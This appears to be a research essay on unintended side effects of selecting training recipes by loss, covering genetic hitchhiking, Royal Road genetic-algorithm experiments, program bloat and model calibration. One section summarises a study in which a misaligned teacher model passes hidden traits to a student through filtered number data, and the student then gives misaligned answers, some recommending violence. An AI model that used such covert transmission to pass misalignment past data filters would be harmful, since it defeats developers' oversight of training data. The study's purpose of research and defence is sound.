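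An optimizer can also make a model easier to shrink while slowing its training. If the optimizer makes smaller updates to smaller weights, weights near zero hardly move, and training relies on the few that are already large. Training converges more slowly and needs careful tuning, but developers can then delete most of the small weights with little effect on performance. Developers who select on loss would tend to reject such an optimizer, because its advantage appears only when someone tries to shrink the model.

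Pascanu and colleagues raise two objections to their own position: a designer could often get the same effect by changing how the model represents its weights, and choosing biases by hand may be worse than letting the data decide. They reply that the optimizer is sometimes easier to change, especially when fine-tuning a finished model, and that every optimizer brings some bias whether or not anyone chose it. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to new methods. The forgetting tests used tiny networks on digits and did not include Muon or a language model, so they make the idea plausible but don't show how large the effect is in pretraining.

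The main reason to doubt that selecting on loss has large effects on other properties is that two models with equal loss on the same data may be unable to differ much. A model's loss is the sum of the text's unpredictability, which no model can remove, and an excess caused by the model's own errors. Two models with no excess would give the same probabilities everywhere in that kind of text. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how far apart models with some excess can be. If both have an excess of ε nats per token, the probabilities they give to any outcome differ by at most √(2ε) on average. This limit is 0.2 for an excess of 0.02 nats, but reaches 1 for an excess of 0.5, which rules nothing out. Nobody knows exactly how unpredictable text is, so the limit for current models is uncertain, but it tightens as loss falls.

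Experiments partly support this view. The test scores of Jordan's fully trained classifiers ranged over 1.4 points, but he estimated that their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Researchers have also found loss-to-loss scaling laws, which relate a model's loss on one body of text to its loss on another. But Jordan's models reached the same accuracy while making different mistakes. About 36 percent of them classified one test image correctly and 61 percent classified another correctly, and success on one barely predicted success on the other. When he tested models on data unlike their training data, he again found genuine differences in quality between runs.

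Pinsker's limit has the same gap because it applies to an average over text like the validation set. It doesn't constrain behaviour on other kinds of text, and it barely constrains behaviour in rare situations. If a situation comes up once in a million tokens and one model's loss there is 10 nats higher, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, far less than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

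## Hitchhiking traits in evolutionary computation

A hitchhiking trait spreads only because it is inherited along with a useful one. Biologists worked out the theory in the 1970s. Computer scientists later observed the same effect in simulated evolution, where the experimenter writes the selection rule and so knows which traits it rewards.

### Hitchhiking in genetics

A new favourable mutation arises on one chromosome, next to whichever versions (alleles) of the neighbouring genes happen to be there. As the mutation's carriers multiply, these alleles multiply with them, even if they do nothing for survival. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, worked out how large the effect should be. According to Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, two other geneticists had introduced the term "hitch-hiking" in 1967 for a pair of linked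 mutations that were both under selection.

Recombination works against hitchhiking. When an organism makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes exchange segments, and this can separate the favourable mutation from its neighbours. Suppose a neighbouring gene has two alleles, a and A, which don't affect survival, and the favourable mutation arises beside a. Let s be the mutation's reproductive advantage, c the chance per generation that recombination separates the two genes, and N the population size. By the time the whole population has the mutation, A has shrunk to roughly this fraction of its original share:

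remaining fraction of A ≈ (c/s) × ln N

The approximation is good only when the result is small. The table uses Maynard Smith and Haigh's exact values for a population of a million and a 10 percent advantage, and assumes that each allele started in half the population.

| Chance of separation per generation | Fraction of A's share that remains | Final share of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 99% |
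| 0.001 | 0.134 | 93% |
| 0.005 | 0.513 | 74% |

Stronger selection helps the hitchhiker, because the beneficial mutation takes over in fewer generations and recombination has less time to separate the two. Hartfield and Otto (2011) point out in *Recombination and Hitchhiking of Deleterious Alleles* that where recombination is rare, even harmful alleles can spread to the whole population alongside advantageous ones.

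### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm uses the same process to search for solutions to a problem. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) describes the usual version. The algorithm starts with a population of random strings of 0s and 1s, each encoding a possible solution. A fitness function scores every string, and selection gives high-scoring strings more offspring. In crossover, the algorithm cuts two parents at the same random point and exchanges the pieces. In mutation, it occasionally flips a bit. The offspring then replace their parents, and the cycle repeats.

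A population of four strings is enough to show a hitchhiking trait. Each string has three blocks of four bits, and a block scores 4 points if all its bits are 1 and 0 points otherwise.

| String | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1111 | 0010 | 0110 | 4 |
| Q | 0101 | 1011 | 1110 | 0 |
| R | 0010 | 0111 | 1101 | 0 |
| S | 1001 | 1101 | 1011 | 0 |

Suppose selection fills three of the next four places with copies of P, because it is the only string with a finished block, and the last with S. The pattern 0010 in block 2 has then gone from one string in four to three in four, although it added nothing to P's fitness. It is the worst second block in the original population, since it needs three flips to become 1111 and each of the others needs only one. Selection has also removed two of those better blocks from the population.

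Crossover can repair some of the damage. If the algorithm cuts P and S after the fourth bit, one child is 1111 1101 1011, which has P's finished block and none of its hitchhikers. If it cuts after the sixth bit, the child is 1111 0001 1011, which still has two of P's zeros. Of the 11 possible cuts, only one separates the finished block from the bit right next to it, but eight separate it from the bit at the far end. Bits closer to the block are therefore more likely to be inherited with it, just as genes close together on a chromosome are more likely to be inherited together.

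### The Royal Road experiments

Researchers long expected crossover to be the main strength of genetic algorithms. *Relative Building-Block Fitness and the Building Block Hypothesis* (1992) describes what John Holland called the building-block hypothesis, which says that a genetic algorithm works well when short, useful pieces from different strings combine into longer, better ones. Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed a family of fitness functions, which they named Royal Roads, to be ideal for this process.

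The simplest of them, R1, uses strings of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block scores 8 points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise, so the best string is all 1s and scores 64. The researchers expected crossover to assemble finished blocks quickly. They expected hill climbing, which changes one string a little at a time, to do badly because its score wouldn't rise until all eight bits in a block were 1.

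In the 1992 experiments, Mitchell and colleagues added bonuses for finished pairs of blocks, finished halves and the finished string, as stepping stones to the best string. The algorithm needed 590 generations on average to find that string with crossover and 1,022 without it, which agreed with the hypothesis. The first surprise was that removing the bonuses for pairs and halves cut the average with crossover from 590 generations to 427, so those bonuses had been slowing the search.

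They traced the delay to hitchhiking. With the bonuses, a string with two finished neighbouring blocks scored 32, against 8 for a string with one block. The descendants of the first such string took over nearly the whole population within a few generations, and they carried whatever zeros it had in its other half. Useful blocks that other strings had already found there became rare or disappeared, so the algorithm had to find them again. Without the bonuses, the same string scored only 16 and took over more slowly.

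The hill climber in that experiment never found the best string. Forrest and Mitchell then tried a different kind, random-mutation hill climbing, which keeps a single string, flips one random bit, and accepts the result if the score is the same or better. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, reports 200 runs of each method on R1 and counts how many strings each one evaluated.

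| Search method | Mean evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | not found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | not found within 256,000 |

The genetic algorithm lost by a factor of ten to one of the simplest possible methods. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the two hill climbers that failed, unlike the winner, accept a flip only if it raises the score. On R1 most flips leave the score unchanged, so these methods soon get stuck and have to restart. The winner accepts such flips, so its unfinished blocks change at random until one happens to be complete.

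In *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell describes a typical run of the genetic algorithm with a population of 128. At the start, two strings had a complete second block, two had a complete fourth and two had a complete eighth, while no string had any of the other five. These three blocks spread fast, but the strings with the second and fourth blocks also had several zeros in the third. A complete third block appeared early and began to multiply, but strings carrying those zeros alongside the second and fourth blocks soon displaced it. The same thing happened when it appeared again later. The first and sixth blocks were affected in a similar way, but less severely.

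Hitchhiking is worst close to a successful block because crossover rarely separates the block from nearby bits. In these runs, the algorithm applied crossover to 70 percent of pairs, cutting at one of 63 possible points. The chance of separating the first block from the next bit was therefore 0.7 × 1/63, or about 1 percent per mating, compared with 0.7 × 56/63, or about 62 percent, for the last bit of the string.

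Huang and Rocha (2003), in *Exploration of RNA Editing and Design of Robust Genetic Algorithms*, saw the same effect on a smaller version with eight blocks of five bits. Their ordinary genetic algorithm found the best string in 17 of 50 runs. In one failed run, the pattern 11010 had spread beside a finished second block and kept the third block from appearing. They added "editors", short patterns that insert or delete bits in a string before the algorithm scores it, loosely modelled on how cells edit RNA. The editors tended to break up the hitchhiking bits, and with five randomly generated editors, all 50 runs succeeded. Versions with two or ten editors did less well, so there can be too little or too much disruption.

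### When hitchhiking weakens

To find out how much hitchhiking slowed the genetic algorithm, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest worked out how fast an "idealized" version without hitchhiking would be. It draws a new random string each time. When the string contains a finished block that the algorithm hasn't yet found, the algorithm copies only that block into a saved string. A real genetic algorithm can't do this, because it would have to know in advance which blocks matter, but the idealized version gives a lower limit on the time a real one would need.

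A random string has a given eight-bit block finished with probability 1/256. The expected number of evaluations until all eight blocks have turned up is approximately:

256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 696

Random-mutation hill climbing takes about 301 evaluations to find one block on its own. With eight blocks, it still tests only one bit at a time, so only an eighth of its flips go to any particular block, and flips in completed blocks are wasted. The expected total is 8 × 301 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 6,549, close to the 6,179 measured. The real genetic algorithm needed almost 90 times as many evaluations as the idealized one. Hitchhiking does not explain all of that gap, because the idealized algorithm also uses information that no real search has.

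The comparison suggests how to reduce hitchhiking. The population should be large and the mutation rate high enough that no position has the same value in nearly every string. Selection should be strong enough to keep good blocks but slow enough that one lucky string doesn't take over. For the same reason, a new block should increase fitness only modestly. Crossover should be frequent. These conditions partly conflict. Frequent mutation, for example, also destroys finished blocks.

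Mitchell and colleagues tested some of this on two later functions, R3 and R4. R3 put 24 meaningless bits between neighbouring blocks, so that cuts would separate the blocks more often, and reduced the reward for progress. With a population of 2,000, hitchhiking fell markedly and examples of every block survived throughout each run. R4 kept the small rewards but had no spacers, and used strings of 128 bits. On R4, the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as hill climbing and got there faster, though neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Belding observes in *Potholes on the Royal Road* that this success came from making the problem easier for the genetic algorithm. He tried to make it harder for hill climbers by adding small dips in fitness, which a method that can flip only one bit at a time can't cross.

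### Bloat in evolved programs

Genetic programming evolves computer programs instead of strings of fixed length. A program is usually a tree of operations, and crossover exchanges branches between two trees. After a few dozen generations, the programs tend to grow much faster than their fitness does, and most of the added code does nothing. For example, an evolved program might compute x + 0 × (y − 3y + 7), where everything after the x could be removed without changing the result. Researchers call this growth bloat. It is a well-documented side effect, since nobody selects for larger programs.

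In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Walter Tackett attributed bloat to hitchhiking, in which useless code spreads through the population because it is attached to useful code. He found that programs did not grow when he chose parents at random, and that they grew faster the more strongly he selected for fitness. This is good evidence that selection causes bloat, but it doesn't show that selection does so through hitchhiking.

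Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf proposed in 1995 that the useless code protects the useful code. If 10 of a program's 20 operations matter, a random cut hits one that matters half the time, but if the program has 100 operations and only the same 10 matter, it does so a tenth of the time. More of the longer program's offspring therefore work as well as their parent. On this account the useless code isn't a hitchhiker, because it helps the programs that carry it leave working descendants.

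Terence Soule and James Foster noted in 1998 that removing a large branch during crossover usually takes out something important, so the offspring that survive have mostly lost small, useless branches. The replacement for a small, useless branch can be any size without doing harm, so survivors gain more code than they lose. Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli argued in 2007 that crossover keeps producing very small programs, which mostly can't solve the problem, and that average size rises as selection removes them.

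In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), William Langdon and Poli gave what seems to be the most general explanation of bloat. Almost any behaviour can be produced by many more long programs than short ones. Once improvements become rare, the search mostly finds new programs that behave exactly like the old ones, and most of those are longer. In later experiments, they used mutation alone to evolve programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail, and the programs still grew. Explanations that depend on crossover can't account for that growth, though the effects they describe may still add to bloat elsewhere.

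The remedy for bloat depends on its cause. If useless code were only hitchhiking, more frequent recombination would remove it. If long programs outnumber short ones, the search needs a penalty for length. Training recipes can bloat in a similar way, as Claude's recipe did in Prime Intellect's trial. That trial did not penalize a useless component for slowing every step, but the original speedrun is judged by time, so such a component would be less likely to be accepted there.

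### A helpful side effect: evolved loss functions

Selection can also improve something that nobody selected for. In *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (2020), Santiago Gonzalez and Risto Miikkulainen evolved loss functions, the formulas that a network minimizes in training, for image classifiers. They represented the formulas as trees, trained networks with them on handwritten digits, and used accuracy on held-out images as fitness. Networks trained with one of the evolved formulas, Baikal, were more accurate than networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard formula.

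Baikal is a strange loss function. With two classes, if p is the probability that the network gives to the correct one, the loss is:

L = ½ × (1/p − ln p − ln(1 − p))

Cross-entropy keeps falling as p, the probability the network assigns to the right answer, approaches 1. Baikal falls to its lowest value, about 1.49, at p = 0.71 and then rises to 2.81 at p = 0.99, which is worse than the 1.69 for a plain guess at p = 0.5. Baikal therefore pushes the network towards the right answer but penalizes it for being too sure, which makes it harder for the network to memorize the training images.

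In *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020), Gonzalez and Miikkulainen analysed a later family of evolved loss functions and found the same balance between a pull towards zero error and a push away from it. They also tested the trained networks on adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Networks trained with the evolved functions were more robust than those trained with cross-entropy. The tests used a simple attack that alters each image in a single step, so stronger attacks might narrow the difference.

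The gain in robustness is probably a correlated response rather than hitchhiking in the strict sense, because the push away from overconfidence seems to help with both new and altered images. The same push could also do harm elsewhere. For example, a two-class network that fitted Baikal perfectly would report only 71 percent confidence in answers that were always right.

### How far the analogy with training recipes goes

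Changes to a training recipe can be linked, much as neighbouring genes are. Suppose a contributor submits code that alters the optimizer, the starting weights and the batch size together. If the optimizer change lowers the loss by 0.010 nats and the batch size change raises it by 0.003, the bundle is still an improvement and the developer accepts all of it. Changes within a bundle have zero chance of being separated, as in the first row of the table of hitchhiking alleles.

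Each new training recipe also builds on the last, so accepted changes accumulate in a single line. This resembles reproduction without crossover more than a genetic algorithm. Charlesworth notes that bacterial geneticists had observed this kind of hitchhiking in 1951, when neutral markers in their cultures suddenly became common or rare as favourable mutations spread. Without recombination, every marker in the successful cell spread with the mutation.

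William Birky and Bruce Walsh simulated this extreme case in *Effects of linkage on rates of molecular evolution* (1988). They found that complete linkage to genes under selection makes harmful mutations spread to the whole population more often and useful ones less often. It doesn't change how often neutral mutations spread, presumably because they are about as likely to be next to a good gene as a bad one. If recipes behave the same way, bundling should let in more components that raise the loss, but a property with no connection to loss should drift no faster than if the developer had accepted bundles at random. Hitchhiking alone would then produce the undirected spread in the earlier 50-round example, not the steady shift.

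In the Royal Road experiments, hitchhiking zeros slowed the search because they occupied places where the fitness function would later reward 1s. The evaluation counts measure only that slowdown. A trait that the function never rewarded would have spread just as easily without affecting the counts. A developer who watches only the loss could miss changes in calibration or memorization in the same way. The experiments show how such a trait spreads, but not how much a language model's unmeasured properties change.

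Recipes differ from genomes in several ways. A genetic algorithm has hundreds of competing strings and a biological population may have millions of members, but a company has one main recipe and perhaps a few rivals. A trait therefore arrives in full when the developer accepts the change, rather than spreading gradually, so a single accident has more influence than it would in a large population.

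People and AI agents also propose changes for reasons, whereas mutations arise without regard to their effects. A contributor who copies a technique from another company's model has some evidence that it did no obvious damage there. This should keep out the worst side effects, but it does little about properties the other company didn't measure either.

The most important difference is that developers can remove one change from a recipe and retrain, even if the change is years old, while an organism cannot undo a particular mutation. Developers can also move one component into a different recipe, which is a very precise kind of crossover. For example, the makers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon without the speedrun's other settings, so they avoided any side effects of those settings.

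Separating the changes in a training recipe does not remove a side effect that the useful change itself causes. Biologists call a gene with several effects pleiotropic, and recombination cannot separate the effects of a single gene. If Muon itself changes what a model memorizes, every model trained with Muon may have that change, whatever else is in its recipe. Developers therefore need to know whether a side effect comes from the improvement itself or from a passenger, a change adopted alongside it that they can drop.

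### Subliminal learning

Training data can also carry traits that have nothing to do with why a developer chose it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues measured this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only correctly formatted answers, which contained just numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of them. The student then named the owl more than 60 percent of the time when asked in various ways for its favourite animal, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such shift. The researchers found similar results with other animals and with trees.

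A model can also pass on a harmful trait in this way. Cloud and colleagues took a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, had it generate numbers, and removed any with obvious bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10 percent of the time, and some of those answers recommended violence. The original model never gave misaligned answers, and students trained on numbers from normal teachers gave them less than 1 percent of the time. The effect also appeared when the training data was code or worked answers to mathematics problems.

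The transfer depends on the starting weights. When teacher and student came from different base models, the student usually did not acquire the trait. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share their initial weights according to Cloud and colleagues, were an exception. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the numbers contained meaningful clues, since such clues would probably have worked on any capable model.

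Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about why shared weights matter, and a simplified version is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how much the model's outputs respond to each weight on some input. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is:

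Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student either towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction. Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's weights changed by Δ = (1, 2), and the output for some input is the sum of the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs differ by 3, the student moves in the direction (3, 3), and the overlap is 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9. Both of the student's weights rise, even if the teacher's trait depended on only one of them. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because Δ then describes a change to some other network. It also covers only small steps, whereas real fine-tuning takes many.

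In a small experiment on handwritten digits, a student network trained on images of pure noise to match only some extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. It then classified more than half of real digits correctly, although its training included no digits or labels. A student with different starting weights did not learn the task this way.

These experiments used data from a single teacher with a deliberately added trait, while a company would mix model-written text with a lot of other data. But companies train models on other models' outputs, and they may keep such data because it lowers the loss or raises a test score. Filtering the text for bad content would not have caught the owl trait, because the numbers contained nothing about owls. A student that shares the teacher's base model could pick up the trait from the same data, though one pretrained from fresh random weights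 probably would not.

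## Calibration

When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent of them are right. Choosing changes by loss protects calibration better than it protects most other properties, because miscalibration raises the loss. But a change can worsen calibration and still lower the loss if it improves the predictions enough in other ways.

### The penalty for miscalibration

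Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions, gives its answer a probability of 90 percent each time, and is right 80 percent of the time. Its average penalty in nats is:

−(0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.545

If it had given 80 percent, the penalty would have been 0.500, and no other figure would have made it lower. Statisticians call a penalty a proper scoring rule if giving the true probability makes the average penalty as low as possible. Cross-entropy and squared error are proper scoring rules, but Baikal, the evolved loss function that penalizes a network for being too sure, is not.

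With a proper scoring rule, the loss splits into two parts:

loss = calibration penalty + remainder

In the example, miscalibration adds 0.044 to the loss. The remaining 0.500 falls when the model gets better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. The table shows the loss for other predicted probabilities if the model were still right 80 percent of the time.

| Probability given | Loss in nats | Calibration penalty |
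|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.526 | 0.026 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 82% | 0.502 | 0.001 |
| 85% | 0.509 | 0.009 |
| 90% | 0.545 | 0.044 |
| 99% | 0.929 | 0.429 |

When miscalibration is small, the loss penalty for it grows roughly with the square of the error. Gross overconfidence therefore raises the loss substantially, but an error of two percentage points barely changes it and can easily go unnoticed.

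Larger calibration errors can also survive selection. Suppose a new recipe produces a model that is right 85 percent of the time but assigns its answers a probability of 95 percent. Its loss is 0.493, which beats a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80 percent of the time, so the developer keeps the change. But miscalibration accounts for 0.070 of that loss, and later changes could remove it, so calibration is unlikely to drift as far as a property the loss doesn't penalize could. Similarly, if the lower softcap in the speedrun record had badly distorted the model's confidence on web text, the model would have had trouble reaching the target loss.

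### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort n predictions into M bins by confidence, which is the probability the model gave to its top answer. In each bin they compare the share of right answers with the average confidence, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

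Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is the share that were right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers with 60 percent confidence and gets 25 right. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 10 and 2.5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.07.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that wide bins make ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. Narrow bins make it too high, because each contains few predictions and its accuracy is noisy. This upward bias also depends on the model's accuracy. When they plotted ECE against error rate for one group of image classifiers,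 the trend went up or down depending on the number of bins. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to put the same number of predictions in each bin.

ECE can also jump when a model's predictions barely change. If a model gives every question a 50 percent chance of yes and half the answers are yes, it is perfectly calibrated. If it then gives 51 percent where the answer is yes and 49 percent where it is no, its ECE rises from 0 to 49 percentage points, as long as the bins separate the two predictions.

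Standard ECE considers only the model's top answer. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adds a class-wise version that checks the probability of each possible answer. Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports ECE alongside AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It warns that a method that improves one can make the other worse.

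### When a low loss implies calibration

Training a model on a proper scoring rule does not guarantee that it will be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this and works out what has to be true for a model to be calibrated. It starts from the fact that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as replacing every 90 percent with 80 percent, would lower its loss.

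They then prove a version for models that are only roughly calibrated. Let g be the most that a smooth adjustment of the model's outputs could reduce its cross-entropy, and let s be its smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE without the sudden jumps. For yes-or-no predictions:

s ≤ √(g/2)

If no such adjustment could reduce the loss by more than 0.02 nats, the calibration error is at most 0.1. If none could reduce it by more than 0.0002 nats, the error is at most 0.01. The bound depends on how much an easy adjustment could still reduce the loss, not on the loss itself, so a weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one.

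Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, can fail this test. In one of Błasiok and colleagues' examples, the answer is always no when a measurement x is below −1, always yes when x is above 1, and equally likely to be yes or no in between. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, so it gives the wrong probabilities. A model that gave 50 percent everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but training logistic regression on a proper scoring rule moves it away from that model, which lowers the loss and makes calibration worse.

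A deep network could use a few extra layers to make the adjustment that logistic regression can't. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers also help, because they would already have added a layer if doing so noticeably reduced the test loss. On this account, repeatedly choosing changes by loss removes the miscalibration that is easy to fix. They present this as an intuition and prove it only for idealized training methods.

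The argument also requires low loss on new data. A network trained many times on the same small dataset can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident about examples it has memorized, which makes it overconfident on new ones. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so their training loss and test loss stay close. A recipe that repeated its data much more often might be less protected against overconfidence, though choosing recipes by validation loss would still rule out severe cases.

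### From tokens to whole answers

Loss measures how well a model predicts each token, but users mostly care about whole answers. A model can phrase the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so its confidence in Paris is spread over every phrasing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured this confidence by asking models each question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence is 70 percent, and a calibrated model should be right on about 70 percent of the questions it answers with that confidence.

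More than 650 evaluations tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Among these models, accuracy and calibration error were unrelated.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the argument about easy adjustments. Suppose a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every phrasing of its most probable answer, but only if it can identify such questions before it writes the first token. They therefore predicted that a model would be well calibrated wherever it can predict the spread of its own answers in advance. They tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict that spread from the question alone.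 The models whose add-ons predicted it well were also better calibrated.

The prediction fails when a base model works through a mathematics problem step by step, because the model can't predict where the working will lead. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the same answer and the rest reach various others, the model's confidence is 60 percent, even though the most common answer in such cases is almost always right. The base models were underconfident in this way.

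This is good evidence that pretraining on next-token loss produces calibration under many recipes, since the models came from several developers. But Nakkiran and colleagues did not test any part of the recipe separately, so they could have missed a difference of a point or two between, say, two optimizers.

Low loss does less to keep a model calibrated over long generated text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared a model's average uncertainty per token as it writes with its loss on human text. The two should be equal. In base models of up to about 70 billion parameters, the uncertainty rose as the text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. During pretraining, a model always continues human text, so its loss doesn't measure how well it continues after its own mistakes, when one odd word can lead to another.

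Scale barely reduced calibration error on encyclopedia articles and stories. Cao and colleagues estimate that cutting the error tenfold would take about 10 billion times as much data. Scale helped moderately with code, which has fewer rare tokens. Newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved faster with size than Llama 2 and Pythia did. Cao and colleagues suspect the reason is the training data, in particular a late stage of training on cleaner and less varied text. That would be a helpful side effect of a data change, but the developers of three of the four families have not published their training details, so outsiders cannot separate the data's effect from that of other changes.

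### Selecting on accuracy instead

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that progress can damage calibration. It compared LeNet, an old five-layer image classifier, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for LeNet.

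They then varied one factor at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider reduced its errors but increased its ECE. Batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network and speeds up training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Reducing weight decay also hurt calibration, which kept improving as they added decay beyond the amount that was best for accuracy. Developers had adopted all of these changes for accuracy or speed.

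Selecting on accuracy does little to protect calibration because accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right. A correct answer given with 51 percent confidence scores the same as one given with 99 percent. Late in one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the error on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the test loss got worse. A simplified calculation shows how both can happen. If a model is right 71 percent of the time with 71 percent confidence, the loss on whether its top answer is right is 0.60 nats. If it is later right 73 percent of the time with 90 percent confidence, that loss is 0.70. A developer would keep the later model if selecting on accuracy and the earlier one if selecting on loss.

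Guo and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence against selecting on validation loss, which would have ruled out some of the miscalibration they found. The results are more relevant to loops that select on benchmark scores. Of the three tasks that Ning and colleagues gave their agents, only the one scored in bits per byte penalized overconfidence. Patel and Han also had to use benchmark scores to compare training data, so a search for better data by their method would not penalize overconfidence either.

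This kind of overconfidence is often easy to fix. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a number T, which developers choose to minimize loss on held-out data. For a two-way choice, T = 1.585 lowers 90 percent confidence to 80 percent. The top answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found a different trend. Some of the newest and most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the convolutions of older designs. At any given accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family based on ResNet, even after temperature scaling. Model size and pretraining data didn't explain this difference. One BiT model had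 an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

Architecture therefore seems to affect calibration beyond its effect on accuracy. But of two equally accurate models, the better calibrated one will usually have the lower loss, so a developer selecting on loss would have tended to choose the Vision Transformer anyway. Minderer and colleagues also compared two BiT models as a hospital might use them, with doctors reviewing low-confidence cases. The model with an error rate 8 points lower cost less overall than the one with slightly better calibration, unless doctors reviewed more than 70 percent of cases.

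### Comparisons of optimizers

For the switch from AdamW to Muon, the closest evidence again comes from small image models. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer ResNet for 10,000 steps with each of four optimizers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photos in ten classes. Two of the optimizers were SGD, which is basic gradient descent on small batches of examples, and SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), which looks for weights where small shifts in any direction don't raise the loss much.

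| Optimizer | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 0.081 ± 0.021 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.061 ± 0.007 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.065 ± 0.016 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.020 ± 0.005 |

In a smaller network trained with Muon, ECE was close to zero on the training images but high on test images, which Morosini and colleagues describe as severe overconfidence. They attribute it to very large margins, meaning that the network scored the right class far above the highest-scoring wrong class. But the table shows no clear difference between Muon and AdamW, because the gap in ECE is much smaller than the variation between runs.

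The optimizer's effect on calibration also depended on the loss. When Morosini and colleagues added two terms to the loss that reward stable margins, ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon but only from 0.061 to 0.045 with AdamW. Muon was therefore better calibrated than AdamW under the new loss, although it had been slightly worse under the original one.

*Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also reports lower ECE with SAM than with SGD on several image networks, even though the learning rate and weight decay were tuned for SGD. SAM calculates two gradients per step instead of one, so selecting by training time would tend to reject it. But SAM's network was also the most accurate in the table, and Morosini and colleagues did not match the optimizers on loss, so part of its better calibration may come from its being a better model.

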